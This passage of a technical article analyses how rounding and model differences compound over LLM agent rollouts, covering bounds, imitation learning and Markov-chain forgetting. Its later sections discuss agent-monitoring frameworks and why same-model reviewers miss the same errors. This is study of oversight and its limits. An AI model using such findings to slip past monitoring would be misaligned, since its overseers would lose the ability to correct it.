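| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and so have more chances to diverge. In bfloat16, the length of an answer from the first model typically varied by about 9,000 tokens between setups. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the 9-point figure amounts to about three of them. On another test, with 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

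Yuan and colleagues show one of the flips. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is the distance between neighboring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step could explain the change. The gap of 0.001 in the disk-space example would disappear in bfloat16, which can store only multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8. Both 5.000 and 4.999 would become 5, and the token would depend on how the software breaks ties.

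Such ties turn out to be common where runs diverge. Du and colleagues ran the same models in bfloat16 and FP16 on the same GPU, again with greedy decoding. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different texts. TinyLlama, the smallest, diverged on 59 of 100 school mathematics problems, and in 30 of those cases the top two logits were exactly tied at the point where the texts split. The error that had built up in earlier layers was about the same whether or not the texts diverged, so the margin mattered more than the size of the disturbance. A typical logit differed by 0.026 between the two formats. (That is an average over the vocabulary, so it can't serve as the δ in a guarantee.)

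Different texts can lead to the same outcome. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote code in the two formats, the texts matched on only 26% of problems, but both programs passed or both failed on 98%. On the mathematics problems, 19 of its 100 results changed between formats. Nine answers were correct only in bfloat16 and 10 only in FP16, so overall accuracy differed by just one point. The model solved barely a quarter of these problems, though. For a Llama model that solved two thirds, only 2% of results changed.

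### Fixes and what they leave open

Thinking Machines rewrote the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller Qwen3 model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. Yuan and colleagues instead store the weights in 16 bits and do the arithmetic in 32 bits, which makes differences between setups rare.

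Du and colleagues tried a repair that takes less computation. They recompute only the final step, from the last vector to the logits, in FP32, and only when the top two logits are less than 0.001 apart. The share of TinyLlama's mathematics answers that matched between formats rose from 41% to 63%, and the model slowed by less than 4%. Recomputing at every step gave 60%, because it also changed tokens that had been safe. The benefit disappeared when the server handled eight requests at once.

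Deterministic inference ensures that the same context gives the same output on a given system. Outputs may still differ between systems. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or software version may change the results, and Du and colleagues found that the standard settings for determinism made repeated runs identical within each format but did not reduce the disagreement between formats. Similar contexts can also give different outputs on the same system. If a tool result includes the time of day, the context at 14:02 differs from the context at 14:03, and a near-tie between tokens can consistently resolve one way at 14:02 and the other way at 14:03.

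A deterministic server can make a fragile decision harder to find. On the ordinary server, 8 of the 1,000 texts said "New York City", which revealed a small margin at the 103rd token. On the deterministic server, a developer could repeat the test a million times and see the same words. To find the small margins, they would have to record the margins or deliberately vary the context.

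## How small differences add up over a rollout

A rollout repeats the chain from context to action, often thousands of times, and each step starts from the results of earlier ones. One way to bound the total effect of many small differences is to track the distance between two runs from step to step, which requires a Lipschitz constant for the entire loop. Another is to bound the probability that the two runs differ at all. This requires no Lipschitz constant, but the two models must behave almost identically in every context they might encounter.

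### The error recursion

Let the state of an agent be its context together with everything it can change, such as the files on a server. One step of the loop turns a state into the next state. Call this map F, and let L be its Lipschitz constant. A second run follows a slightly different map G, perhaps because it uses a quantized copy of the model. Suppose that F and G never send the same state to results more than ε apart. If the two runs are in states x and x′ at step t, a distance e(t) apart, the triangle inequality combines the two effects as it did for a single model call:

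e(t + 1) ≤ L · e(t) + ε.

If both runs start in the same state, then e(1) ≤ ε, e(2) ≤ Lε + ε and e(3) ≤ L²ε + Lε + ε. After t steps,

e(t) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).

The right-hand side is tε if L is exactly 1, and ε(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. With ε = 0.001, the bounds after 1,000 steps are:

| L | Bound on the distance |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.5 × 10³⁹ |
| 1.01 | 2,096 |
| 1.001 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1 |
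| 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |

If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. If L is 1, it grows by ε per step, and if L is below 1 (a contraction), it stays below ε/(1 − L). An initial gap adds Lᵗ times its size to the bound after t steps.

A Lipschitz constant L slightly above 1 does little harm if the rollout is short enough. With L = 1 + 1/T, the bound after T steps is less than 1.72 times the linear bound for L = 1, so L can be about 1.001 for a rollout of 1,000 steps. The transformers with enforced bounds have much larger constants. Even the one with a bound of 10 would allow differences to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ over that rollout, and its constant covers only the path from embeddings to logits. A loop that includes greedy decoding has no finite L in vector distance, because when two tokens are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change in the logits can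 change which one is chosen.

### Adding up the chance of a different token

Now suppose that two models read the same context, and that in every context their next-token distributions are at most η apart in total variation. As with a single token, we can pair the random draws so that the two tokens differ with a probability of at most η. Start both models from the same prompt and pair the draws at every token. As long as all the tokens so far agree, both models are reading the same text, so the next pair again differs with a probability of at most η. The probability of a difference anywhere in T tokens is therefore at most the sum of the one-step probabilities:

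total variation distance between rollouts ≤ Tη.

Tool results add nothing to the sum if the environment responds to the same actions with the same probabilities in both runs. If the probabilities differ, each tool call adds the distance between them.

This argument doesn't need L because it never compares two different contexts. Once a single token differs, the two rollouts count as completely different, which is the worst case.

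If no logit differs by more than δ, then η is at most δ/2 at temperature 1, and the bound is Tδ/2. For δ = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens and is vacuous from then on. An agent may write that many tokens before its first tool call.

The same method can handle a changed prompt. If two runs differ only in one word of the instructions, we can treat the second run as a different model that always reads the other word in that place. Then δ is the largest change that swapping the word makes to any logit in any later context. If the swap is from "passed" to "failed" in a backup report, δ should be large.

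### A bound that grows with the square root of the length

The sum is too pessimistic for long rollouts, and a different measure of mismatch improves it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average, over tokens drawn from p, of the logarithm of each token's probability under p divided by its probability under q. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove both the summed bound and a sharper one based on this divergence. Deriving the sharper bound from a limit on the logits takes four steps.

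1. Let p come from the logits zᵢ and q from zᵢ + cᵢ, where every cᵢ lies between −δ and δ. Substituting the softmax formula gives KL(p‖q) = log(Σ pᵢ exp(cᵢ)) − Σ pᵢcᵢ.
2. Replace each cᵢ by s·cᵢ and let s rise from 0 to 1. The expression starts at zero with slope zero. Its second derivative is the variance of numbers between −δ and δ, which is at most δ². Integrating twice shows that the divergence at s = 1 is at most δ²/2.
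3. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The divergence between rollouts is therefore the sum of the average one-step divergences, which is at most Tδ²/2. This is the chain rule for KL divergence.
4. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation distance is at most √(KL/2).

Together these steps give

total variation distance between rollouts ≤ δ√T/2.

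At another sampling temperature τ, δ/τ takes the place of δ.

Coin tosses show where the square root comes from. Suppose each token is "heads" or "tails", and the first model gives both the same logit. The second model raises the logit of "heads" by 0.01 and lowers the logit of "tails" by 0.01, so it writes "heads" 50.5% of the time. In 200 tokens, the first model writes 100 heads on average and the second writes 101, but chance typically moves the count by about 7, so a reader could hardly tell which model wrote the text. In 100,000 tokens, the averages are 500 apart and chance typically moves the count by only about 158, so the two models are easy to tell apart.

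| Tokens | Summed bound | Square-root bound | Actual distance for the coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 1.58 | 0.89 |

The square-root bound is still informative at 10,000 tokens, well past the length where the summed bound becomes vacuous. At 100,000 tokens, or 1,000 steps of 100 tokens each, the square-root bound is vacuous too. No proof that uses only δ could give a much better bound at this length, because the actual distance for the coins is 0.89. A useful guarantee would need a smaller δ or more information about the models. To keep the distance below 0.01 over 100,000 tokens, δ would have to be about 0.00006.

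Rounding alone can exceed that. Du and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 0.026 between two number formats. Even if that were the largest difference for any logit, the square-root bound would reach 1 at about 5,900 tokens.

A total variation bound of 0.5 is also a weak limit on rare disasters. If the original model wipes a disk in one rollout in a million, the bound allows the changed model to do so in half of its rollouts. Using the divergence directly gives a tighter limit. The divergence is at most 0.5 for 10,000 tokens and δ = 0.01, and it can't increase when we look only at whether the disk was wiped. That caps the probability of a wiped disk at about 5%, which is still 50,000 times the original risk.

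### When the divergence is infinite

The KL divergence is infinite if p gives some token a positive probability and q gives it zero. Softmax never produces an exact zero from finite logits, but truncated sampling does. In the earlier top-p example, the divergence from the distribution that includes the third token to the one that excludes it is infinite, while the total variation distance is 0.101. At temperature zero, the divergence is zero if both models pick the same token and infinite if they don't. The summed bound still holds in these cases, though it may be vacuous.

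A finite divergence can be just as damaging. Li, Liu and colleagues give an example in which switching experts in a mixture-of-experts model lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001, which gives a divergence of about 5.9 at that token. If every rollout passed through such a context, the square-root argument would give a bound of 1.7 from this token alone.

The paper addresses a harder problem than bounding the distance between texts. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the text and another computes the updates, and their copies of the model disagree slightly. The paper bounds the resulting error in an estimate of how much an update improves the average reward. For 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound on this error is 1,677, although the reward never exceeds 1. The paper's tightest bound, which requires some extra information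 about the two copies, is 4.1. The distance between the texts is at most 0.45 for the same length and per-token limit.

### Contexts that appear only after an error

Finding a δ that holds in every context is harder than the arithmetic. Suppose a developer compares an agent with its quantized copy on rollouts that went well, and the logits never differ by more than 0.01. In 5% of all rollouts, both versions mistype a folder name. The original reads the error message and corrects itself, while the copy continues in the wrong folder. The successful rollouts don't show this difference, but it can put the two distributions over rollouts 0.05 apart in total variation.

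The chain rule needs only the average divergence over the contexts that one of the models reaches on its own, so a rare context counts only in proportion to its probability. But that average depends on the tasks and users. Li, Liu and colleagues also show that a small average does not limit the maximum. In their example, the models diverge by 1 in a context of probability p and agree everywhere else, so the average approaches zero as p does, while the maximum remains 1. An attacker who can deliberately produce that context can make it common, which raises the average.

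Contexts that contain errors also differ in kind from those that don't. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first word. If each step succeeded independently with 99% probability, half of the runs would still be error-free after 69 steps. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps.

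The researchers then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the model was at the 100th word. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the record had no mistakes, so long contexts did some harm by themselves. Larger models were no less affected by earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected.

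Agents that do real work show a similar pattern. In the runs that *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examined, the first error tended to come early, and accuracy per step never recovered. But hard tasks produce both early and later errors, so such records can't prove that the first error caused the rest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this objection to much of the evidence on long runs. Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem by inserting the errors themselves.

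### Imitation learning and the cost of leaving the expert's path

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains programs to copy an expert's recorded behavior, have studied for years how small differences add up over a rollout. These programs learn a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state. If a policy is trained only on an expert's successful drives, for example, its training data has no examples of steering back onto the road.

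Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the rollout length. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then the policy's expected total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuitive explanation. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a policy that never recovers incurs a loss at every remaining step. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.00001 and a loss of 1 at each of those steps, the expected total is about 5, and the bound is 10. If the policy always recovered immediately, the expected number of errors would be 0.01.

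The summed bound leads to the same result. The policy leaves the expert's path with probability at most Tε, and leaving adds at most T to the total loss, so the expected added loss is at most T²ε. The growth is polynomial because the loss at each step is capped, however far the policy has strayed.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the quadratic growth does occur and quotes a formula for one such case. The formula fits a simple task in which a model should write the same bit 1,000 times. The model copies the previous bit but flips it with a probability of 0.1% at each step. It averages one mistake over the 1,000 steps when given the correct previous bit each time, but about 284 when it copies its own output, because each flip persists until the next one.

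DAgger reduces compounding errors by letting the learner act, asking the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and adding the answers to the training data. If ε is the learner's error rate in those states, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only linearly with T.

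*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to software agents. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 30 billion. After ordinary training on the teacher's successful runs, the student solved 22.9% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, and with DAgger it solved 27.3%. In contexts that the student reached, the KL divergence between student and teacher fell to about 0.10 per token with ordinary training and then rose to 0.126. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

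The chain rule uses this average, so we can insert it into Pinsker's inequality, and the bound reaches 1 after only 20 tokens. The student's texts may therefore be almost completely different from the teacher's. They could still be correct, because a programming task has many solutions, but we can't use the bound to show that the student behaves like its teacher.

### When the length drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the cost of imitation need not grow with length at all. They studied the log-loss, the standard training objective for language models, which rewards a policy for giving a high probability to the expert's recorded actions. The probabilities of all the actions in a rollout multiply to the probability of the rollout, so this objective fits whole rollouts and not just single steps. For an expert that always acts the same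 way in a given state, the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · log(2N/p)/n

with a probability of at least 1 − p. Here n is the number of recorded rollouts, N is the number of policies that the learner can choose from, and R is the largest possible total reward. T does not appear.

The proof uses the shared history of the expert and the learner up to their first disagreement. Because of this, the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is in control. This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. If the chance of any error in a whole rollout stays fixed, the rate per step must fall as rollouts get longer.

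The result assumes that one of the N policies matches the expert exactly and that the total reward doesn't grow with the length of the rollout, as when a task either succeeds or fails. It also assumes that the policy uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. Otherwise, N grows with T. If the expert's choices are partly random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

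A bound that doesn't grow with length can still be very large. A model with 4 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 64 billion possible settings. With R = 1, the formula gives a bound below 1 only after about 355 billion recorded rollouts.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and the shortfall did not grow noticeably with the length of the rollout. It did grow when a small transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the task, because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

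Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where no available policy matches the expert, as usually happens when a small model learns from a large one. Even if the best available model is very close to the expert over whole sequences, training on the log-loss can select a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert (a measure related to total variation) is larger than the best model's by a factor proportional to sequence length. The paper proves that no objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid growth at this rate in general. Better methods exist in principle, but they take far too much computation to be practical.

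### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A robot that sets the force on a joint chooses from a continuous range, so even a well-trained policy almost never matches the expert exactly. If any mismatch counts as a difference, the two policies differ at every step, and bounds based on total variation are vacuous.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when actions are continuous, an imitation learner's errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where disturbances die out exponentially fast. In the paper's tasks, the expert and the system are both smooth and deterministic. A learner can closely match the expert's actions on the expert's own path, but for any smooth policy it learns, there is a task on which its error when acting on its own for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the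 achievable training error, up to a cap. At 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130.

How can errors grow if the system is stable? The L in the recursion belongs to the whole loop, and two well-behaved parts can form an unstable loop. Take two systems with a state x and an action u:

- In system A, the next state is 0.5x + u, and the expert chooses u = −0.9x. The loop multiplies x by −0.4.
- In system B, the next state is −0.5x + u, and the expert chooses u = 0.9x. The loop multiplies x by 0.4.

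Both systems are stable with or without their experts. But if a learner uses A's expert in system B, the loop multiplies x by −1.4, so every error grows by 40% per step. In the actual proof, the learner cannot tell from the recorded behavior which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in either system, but it would not imitate the expert.

The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and add the same random noise in every state. This particular construction no longer applies if a policy breaks any one of these restrictions. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain imitation works if the expert's recorded paths are spread widely enough for the learner to see what to do when slightly off course.

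### What carries over to agents that write tokens

The exponential lower bound does not apply directly to a language model agent. Its actions are discrete, so it can match a reference exactly with high probability. Its context also includes earlier steps, and the randomness in its actions depends on its input. An agent that controls a continuous process by writing numbers, such as a valve setting every minute, is less clearly exempt. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the error from rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values can grow exponentially.

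The quadratic bound still applies, with ε as the probability of a wrong action in contexts from the reference runs. It is an upper limit, and an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better. Without such recovery, the dependence on rollout length can't be removed. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) proves this for chains of skills in which one mistake can lead to a state from which the model never produces the right answer.

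The result of Foster and colleagues carries over less well. Language models do share weights across steps and train on the log-loss, but developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, where there may be no expert to match. The result also requires that some available policy match the expert, and this condition fails when a small model copies a large one.

A simple model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* shows how much recovery matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never repaired, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps, and practically none survive 1,000. If a run with an error has a 50% chance of recovering at each step, about 77% survive 100 steps and 7% survive 1,000. The rates are illustrative, and a Lipschitz bound on the language model doesn't determine any of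 them.

### The environment's own sensitivity

Even if a model is smooth, the environment it acts in may not be. Suppose the agent freeing up disk space should run `rm -r backups/old`, which deletes one subfolder. If it inserts a space and writes `rm -r backups /old`, the command deletes the entire backups folder. The commands differ by one character, but the difference in their effects depends on how much else the folder contains, so no single constant can bound it for every server.

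A smaller Lipschitz constant for the model can make a stray space in an action less likely, but it can't reduce the effect of the space once it is there. An action can't change by less than one character, so it either stays the same or the change has its full effect.

The probabilistic bounds hold however sharply the environment reacts to small differences, because an environment that responds to both models in the same way can't increase the total variation distance between their rollouts. But the expected damage can still rise by as much as that distance times the largest possible loss. With a distance of 0.001 and 10 million files at risk, that is up to 10,000 more lost files per rollout on average. The expected damage can be arbitrarily large if the possible loss has no limit.

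An environment can also magnify small differences gradually. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in smooth but unstable systems with continuous actions, no method that learns only from recorded behavior can keep these differences from growing exponentially in the worst case.

The factor u in the bound of Ross and colleagues is the loss from a single wrong action when a competent expert takes over afterwards, and developers can often reduce it without changing the model. If an agent takes a wrong action in one step in 10,000, measured in the contexts it actually reaches, a rollout of 1,000 steps contains 0.1 wrong actions on average. If the server keeps snapshots and restoring one takes five minutes, the expected loss is at most 30 seconds per rollout. Without snapshots, even the expert can't recover deleted files, and the bound rises to a tenth of the value of everything the agent can delete.

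## When an agent loop would forget a disturbance

If each step of an agent loop is a contraction, the effect of a disturbance shrinks as the loop runs. Several recent papers use this kind of effect to derive bounds for agents. To judge these bounds, we need to know what a contraction guarantees and what in an agent loop could produce one.

### Two theorems about forgetting

The Banach fixed-point theorem covers loops without randomness. Suppose that a map F takes every state to a next state in the same space, with a Lipschitz constant α below 1. (The space must also be complete, which means roughly that it has no missing limit points.) Then there is exactly one fixed point, a state x* with F(x*) = x*, and every run approaches it:

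d(xₜ, x*) ≤ αᵗ · d(x₀, x*).

For example, the map F(x) = x/2 + 1 has the fixed point 2. A run that starts at 0 continues with 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and one that starts at 10 continues with 6, 4 and 3. After 20 steps, both runs are within 0.00001 of 2, so their starting points make almost no difference.

The run has to settle because each move is at most α times as long as the one before, so the lengths of all the moves add up to a finite total. There can't be two fixed points, because F would have to both shrink the distance between them and leave it unchanged.

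An agent that samples its tokens doesn't settle into one state, but the probabilities of its states can settle. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. An agent loop is a Markov chain if its state includes everything that affects its future. Let P(x, ·) be the distribution of the next state after state x. The Dobrushin coefficient of the chain is the largest total variation distance between two such distributions:

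δ(P) = max over x and y of TV(P(x, ·), P(y, ·)).

One step of the chain multiplies the distance between any two distributions over states by at most δ(P). If δ(P) is below 1, the step is a contraction, and the chain converges to the same stationary distribution wherever it starts.

Take an agent that is either on task or off task. If it is on task, it stays there with a probability of 90% at each step. If it is off task, it returns with a probability of 30%. The Dobrushin coefficient is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the effect of the starting state shrinks by 40% per step:

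| Steps | On task, if it started on task | On task, if it started off task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| 2 | 84% | 48% | 36 points |
| 5 | 76.9% | 69.2% | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 75.2% | 74.5% | 0.6 points |

Pairing the random draws of two runs, as in earlier sections, explains the shrinkage. Whatever states the runs are in, we can pair their draws so that they land in the same state with probability at least 1 − δ(P), here 40%. Once they do, their states match from then on.

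### A language model as a Markov chain

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, applied this theory to a language model that keeps writing on its own. Suppose the vocabulary has N tokens and the model can read at most K tokens at once. Each possible text of up to K tokens is a state. Once the text reaches K tokens, the model drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one.

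Over fewer than K steps, the Dobrushin coefficient of this chain is exactly 1. If two full windows differ in their newest token, that token remains in the window for another K − 1 steps, so the two runs can't reach the same state before then. After K steps, the model has replaced the whole window. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any full window can then follow any other. Zekri and colleagues conclude that the chain has a single stationary distribution, which doesn't depend on the prompt. After n steps, with n at least K, the probability of being in any given state differs from its stationary value by at most

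(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows written and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps.

ε can't exceed 1/Nᴷ, because it is the smallest of the probabilities of reaching each of the Nᴷ full windows from a given start, and those probabilities add up to 1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, this ceiling is about 10⁻⁹⁶²³, so the bound takes at least 10⁹⁶²⁶ tokens to fall to one half. (Zekri and colleagues plotted the bound for larger models with ε set to 10⁻⁶, far above the ceiling for any real language model.) Even a bound of one half would be of little use, because it applies to the probability of one particular window, which is typically tiny anyway.

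The bound is also extremely loose. A model that ignored its context and chose every token uniformly at random would forget its prompt completely after K tokens. Its ε is 1/Nᴷ, the highest possible value, but the bound still falls to one half only after 10⁹⁶²⁶ tokens. A real model might forget quickly too, but the theorem can't show that at any practical length.

To show forgetting in a case small enough to compute, Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model on a sequence of 40 binary digits. Each digit is 0 if the sum of the previous three is even and 1 if it is odd. With two tokens and a window of three, the model has only 14 states, so its matrix of transition probabilities fits on a page.

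| Sampling temperature | Steps to reach the stationary distribution |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | not reached after 1,000,000 |
| 1 | about 300 |
| 2 | about 30 |

The digit rule suggests why temperature matters so much. If a model followed the rule exactly, the window 000 would produce zeros forever and 111 would produce ones forever. The output can switch from one pattern to the other only if the model breaks the rule. Because the logits are divided by the temperature, a model that breaks the rule with a probability of 1% at temperature 1 would break it with a probability of about 9% at temperature 2 and one in 10 billion at temperature 0.2.

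The toy model forgets its starting point faster when it makes more mistakes. Random behavior is an easy way to get a contraction, but it is useless for an agent. The proof of forgetting also fails for many ordinary settings. At temperature zero, a model can have several separate cycles and never move between them. Truncated sampling can have the same effect because it gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero.

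### A context that only grows

An agent usually keeps its history for as long as it fits in the context window. If a tool result reads "passed" in one run and "failed" in another, and both runs only append text, the two contexts will always differ in that place. A distance that compares the texts position by position therefore can't shrink, and the Dobrushin coefficient of the full state stays at 1 however many steps we combine.

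If distance is measured as the share of tokens that differ, appending the same text to any two contexts shrinks the distance between them. A single changed token is 0.1% of a 1,000-token context but 0.001% of a 100,000-token context. This decline is therefore not evidence that the agent loop forgets the disturbance.

The old word's influence on the next action can fade even though the word remains in the context. Once the agent has moved on to another task, its next command may be almost the same whether an old log contains "passed" or "failed". But nothing guarantees that this influence stays small, because attention can reach any token in the context. The old word may still determine whether the agent deletes the old files 800 steps later.

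The full state can contract only when the surrounding program drops or shortens text, as Codex does when its prompt gets too long. A summary can erase a disturbance or make it more prominent. Suppose two runs differ in one line, and the program replaces each run's 5,000 lines of history with a 50-line summary. If both summaries contain the line "checked the backup", the two contexts may become identical. If one summary contains "backup failed, do not delete" instead, the difference remains and is now one line in 50 rather than one in 5,000. Summarizing has no effect on differences outside the context.

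Cutting off old text doesn't guarantee that the loop will forget a mistake either, because the model can copy the mistake forward before the original leaves the window. If it restates a wrong customer number every 500 tokens, a window of 2,048 tokens will always contain that number.

### Forgetting the instructions

Complete forgetting would also be harmful, because the agent would lose the user's instruction, which is part of the starting context. The stationary distribution in Zekri and colleagues' theorem is the same for every prompt, so an agent that reached it would behave the same way whether the user had asked for a summary of a report or a new website.

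A useful agent should forget disturbances and remember its instruction. We can write this as a contraction for each fixed instruction u. Let Vᵤ(s) be a score that is zero if state s is consistent with carrying out u and grows as the state departs from it. The agent then needs constants α < 1 and ε such that

average of Vᵤ(next state) ≤ α · Vᵤ(current state) + ε.

Over a long rollout, the average score then ends up at most ε/(1 − α). We can apply this to the two-state agent by scoring it 1 when it is off task and 0 when it is on task. Its chance of being off task at the next step is 10% if it is on task now and 70% if it is off task, so α = 0.6 and ε = 0.1. The bound is therefore 0.25, which is exactly the share of time the agent spends off task in the long run.

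This condition doesn't require two runs to approach each other. One agent may write a program in Python and another in Rust, and both can have a score of zero. The condition also allows different instructions to lead to different behavior, which a contraction of the whole state rules out.

A Lipschitz constant of the network seems unlikely to establish such a property. The user's instruction and a web page the agent has read are both tokens in the same context. A sentence such as "delete the test files" should have a lasting effect if the user wrote it and none if it came from the web page, but a single constant for the whole context doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Irreversible damage also breaks the property, because the score can then never return to zero.

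Contraction can also lead an agent to an unwanted state. If the two-state agent instead stayed on task with a probability of only 70% and returned from being off task with a probability of 10%, its Dobrushin coefficient would still be 0.6. It would forget its starting state just as fast, but it would end up off task 75% of the time. An agent that eventually repeats the same failed command from every starting point is also contracting. The state it moves toward is called an attractor, whether or not anyone wants the agent there.

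### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent against a list of rules after each turn. The agent must never break the hard rules, such as a ban on revealing personal data. It may briefly break soft ones, such as keeping a professional tone, and the program then prompts it to correct itself. A drift score D, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of rules broken with the difference between the agent's recent actions and a reference distribution.

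The paper models the score with an equation from physics, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

The score D rises at a drift rate α, falls at a recovery rate γ times its current value, and receives random pushes of typical size σ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2, the rise and fall balance at D = 0.1. If two copies of the process receive the same random pushes, the gap between them shrinks by about 18% per unit of time.

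The theorem follows by standard calculations. In the long run, the score has a normal distribution with mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ), and the probability of exceeding the mean by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). The paper emphasizes the case where recovery is faster than drift (γ > α), which puts the mean below 1. The score can't exceed 1 by definition, so this result excludes practically nothing. The mean is usefully small only when γ is many times α. Any positive γ produces contraction, whether or not it exceeds α.

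The spring is part of the definition of the model. The paper describes γ as a setting that depends on how often the program checks the rules and how aggressively it intervenes, but the definition doesn't derive a value of γ from either. The paper then fits γ to data from 12-turn conversations about financial advice. Four models each completed 30 conversations with a contract and 30 without:

| Model | Average drift | Highest drift | Successful recoveries |
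|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.109 | 0.169 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.069 | 0.144 | 50% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 17% |

The fitted curves explain between 49% and 75% of the variation in drift, but their shape doesn't match the scores. A score pulled toward its final level as if by a spring would change fastest at the beginning and then flatten out. GPT-5.2's score instead stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the twelfth. The other models' scores were also stable at first and rose later. Twelve turns are too few to show whether the rise would have stopped.

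*Agent Behavioral Contracts* reports no drift scores for the conversations without a contract, so its data can't show how much the contract reduced drift. A separate experiment comes closer to testing this. It compared versions of the contract with different parts removed, in 600 six-turn conversations. If recovery supplies γ, removing it should raise the average drift. For each of the four models, the average was the same to three decimals with and without recovery, for example 0.084 for GPT-5.2 and 0.153 for Mistral Large 3. The program scores each turn before any correction, so a correction could affect only the scores of later turns, and it had no visible effect on those.

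The same paper contains a simpler bound that needs no spring. If the agent complies with the rules at each step with probability q, and the program repairs a violation with probability r, then the chance that the program repairs every violation in T steps is at least 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r). With q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and 100 steps, this bound is 95%, compared with a 37% chance of having no violations at all. The bound falls to 50% at 1,000 steps and zero at 2,000. The developer has to measure q and r, and r can vary widely between models, as the last column of the table shows.

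Some developers hope to raise r by having another agent review the work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the original framework's assumption that agents working in sequence fail independently, using 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one did. If each agent fails on 39% of tasks, for example, both would fail on about 15% of tasks if their failures were independent, but on about 37% with a 90% overlap. A reviewer that tends to miss the same errors as the writer therefore does little to raise r for those errors. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap.

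### Errors that fade by assumption

In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied how errors add up when an agent makes T tool calls in a row. They scored each response's distortion from 0 to 1, combining missing or wrong facts with difference in meaning, and added up the scores. An extended abstract appeared at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents.

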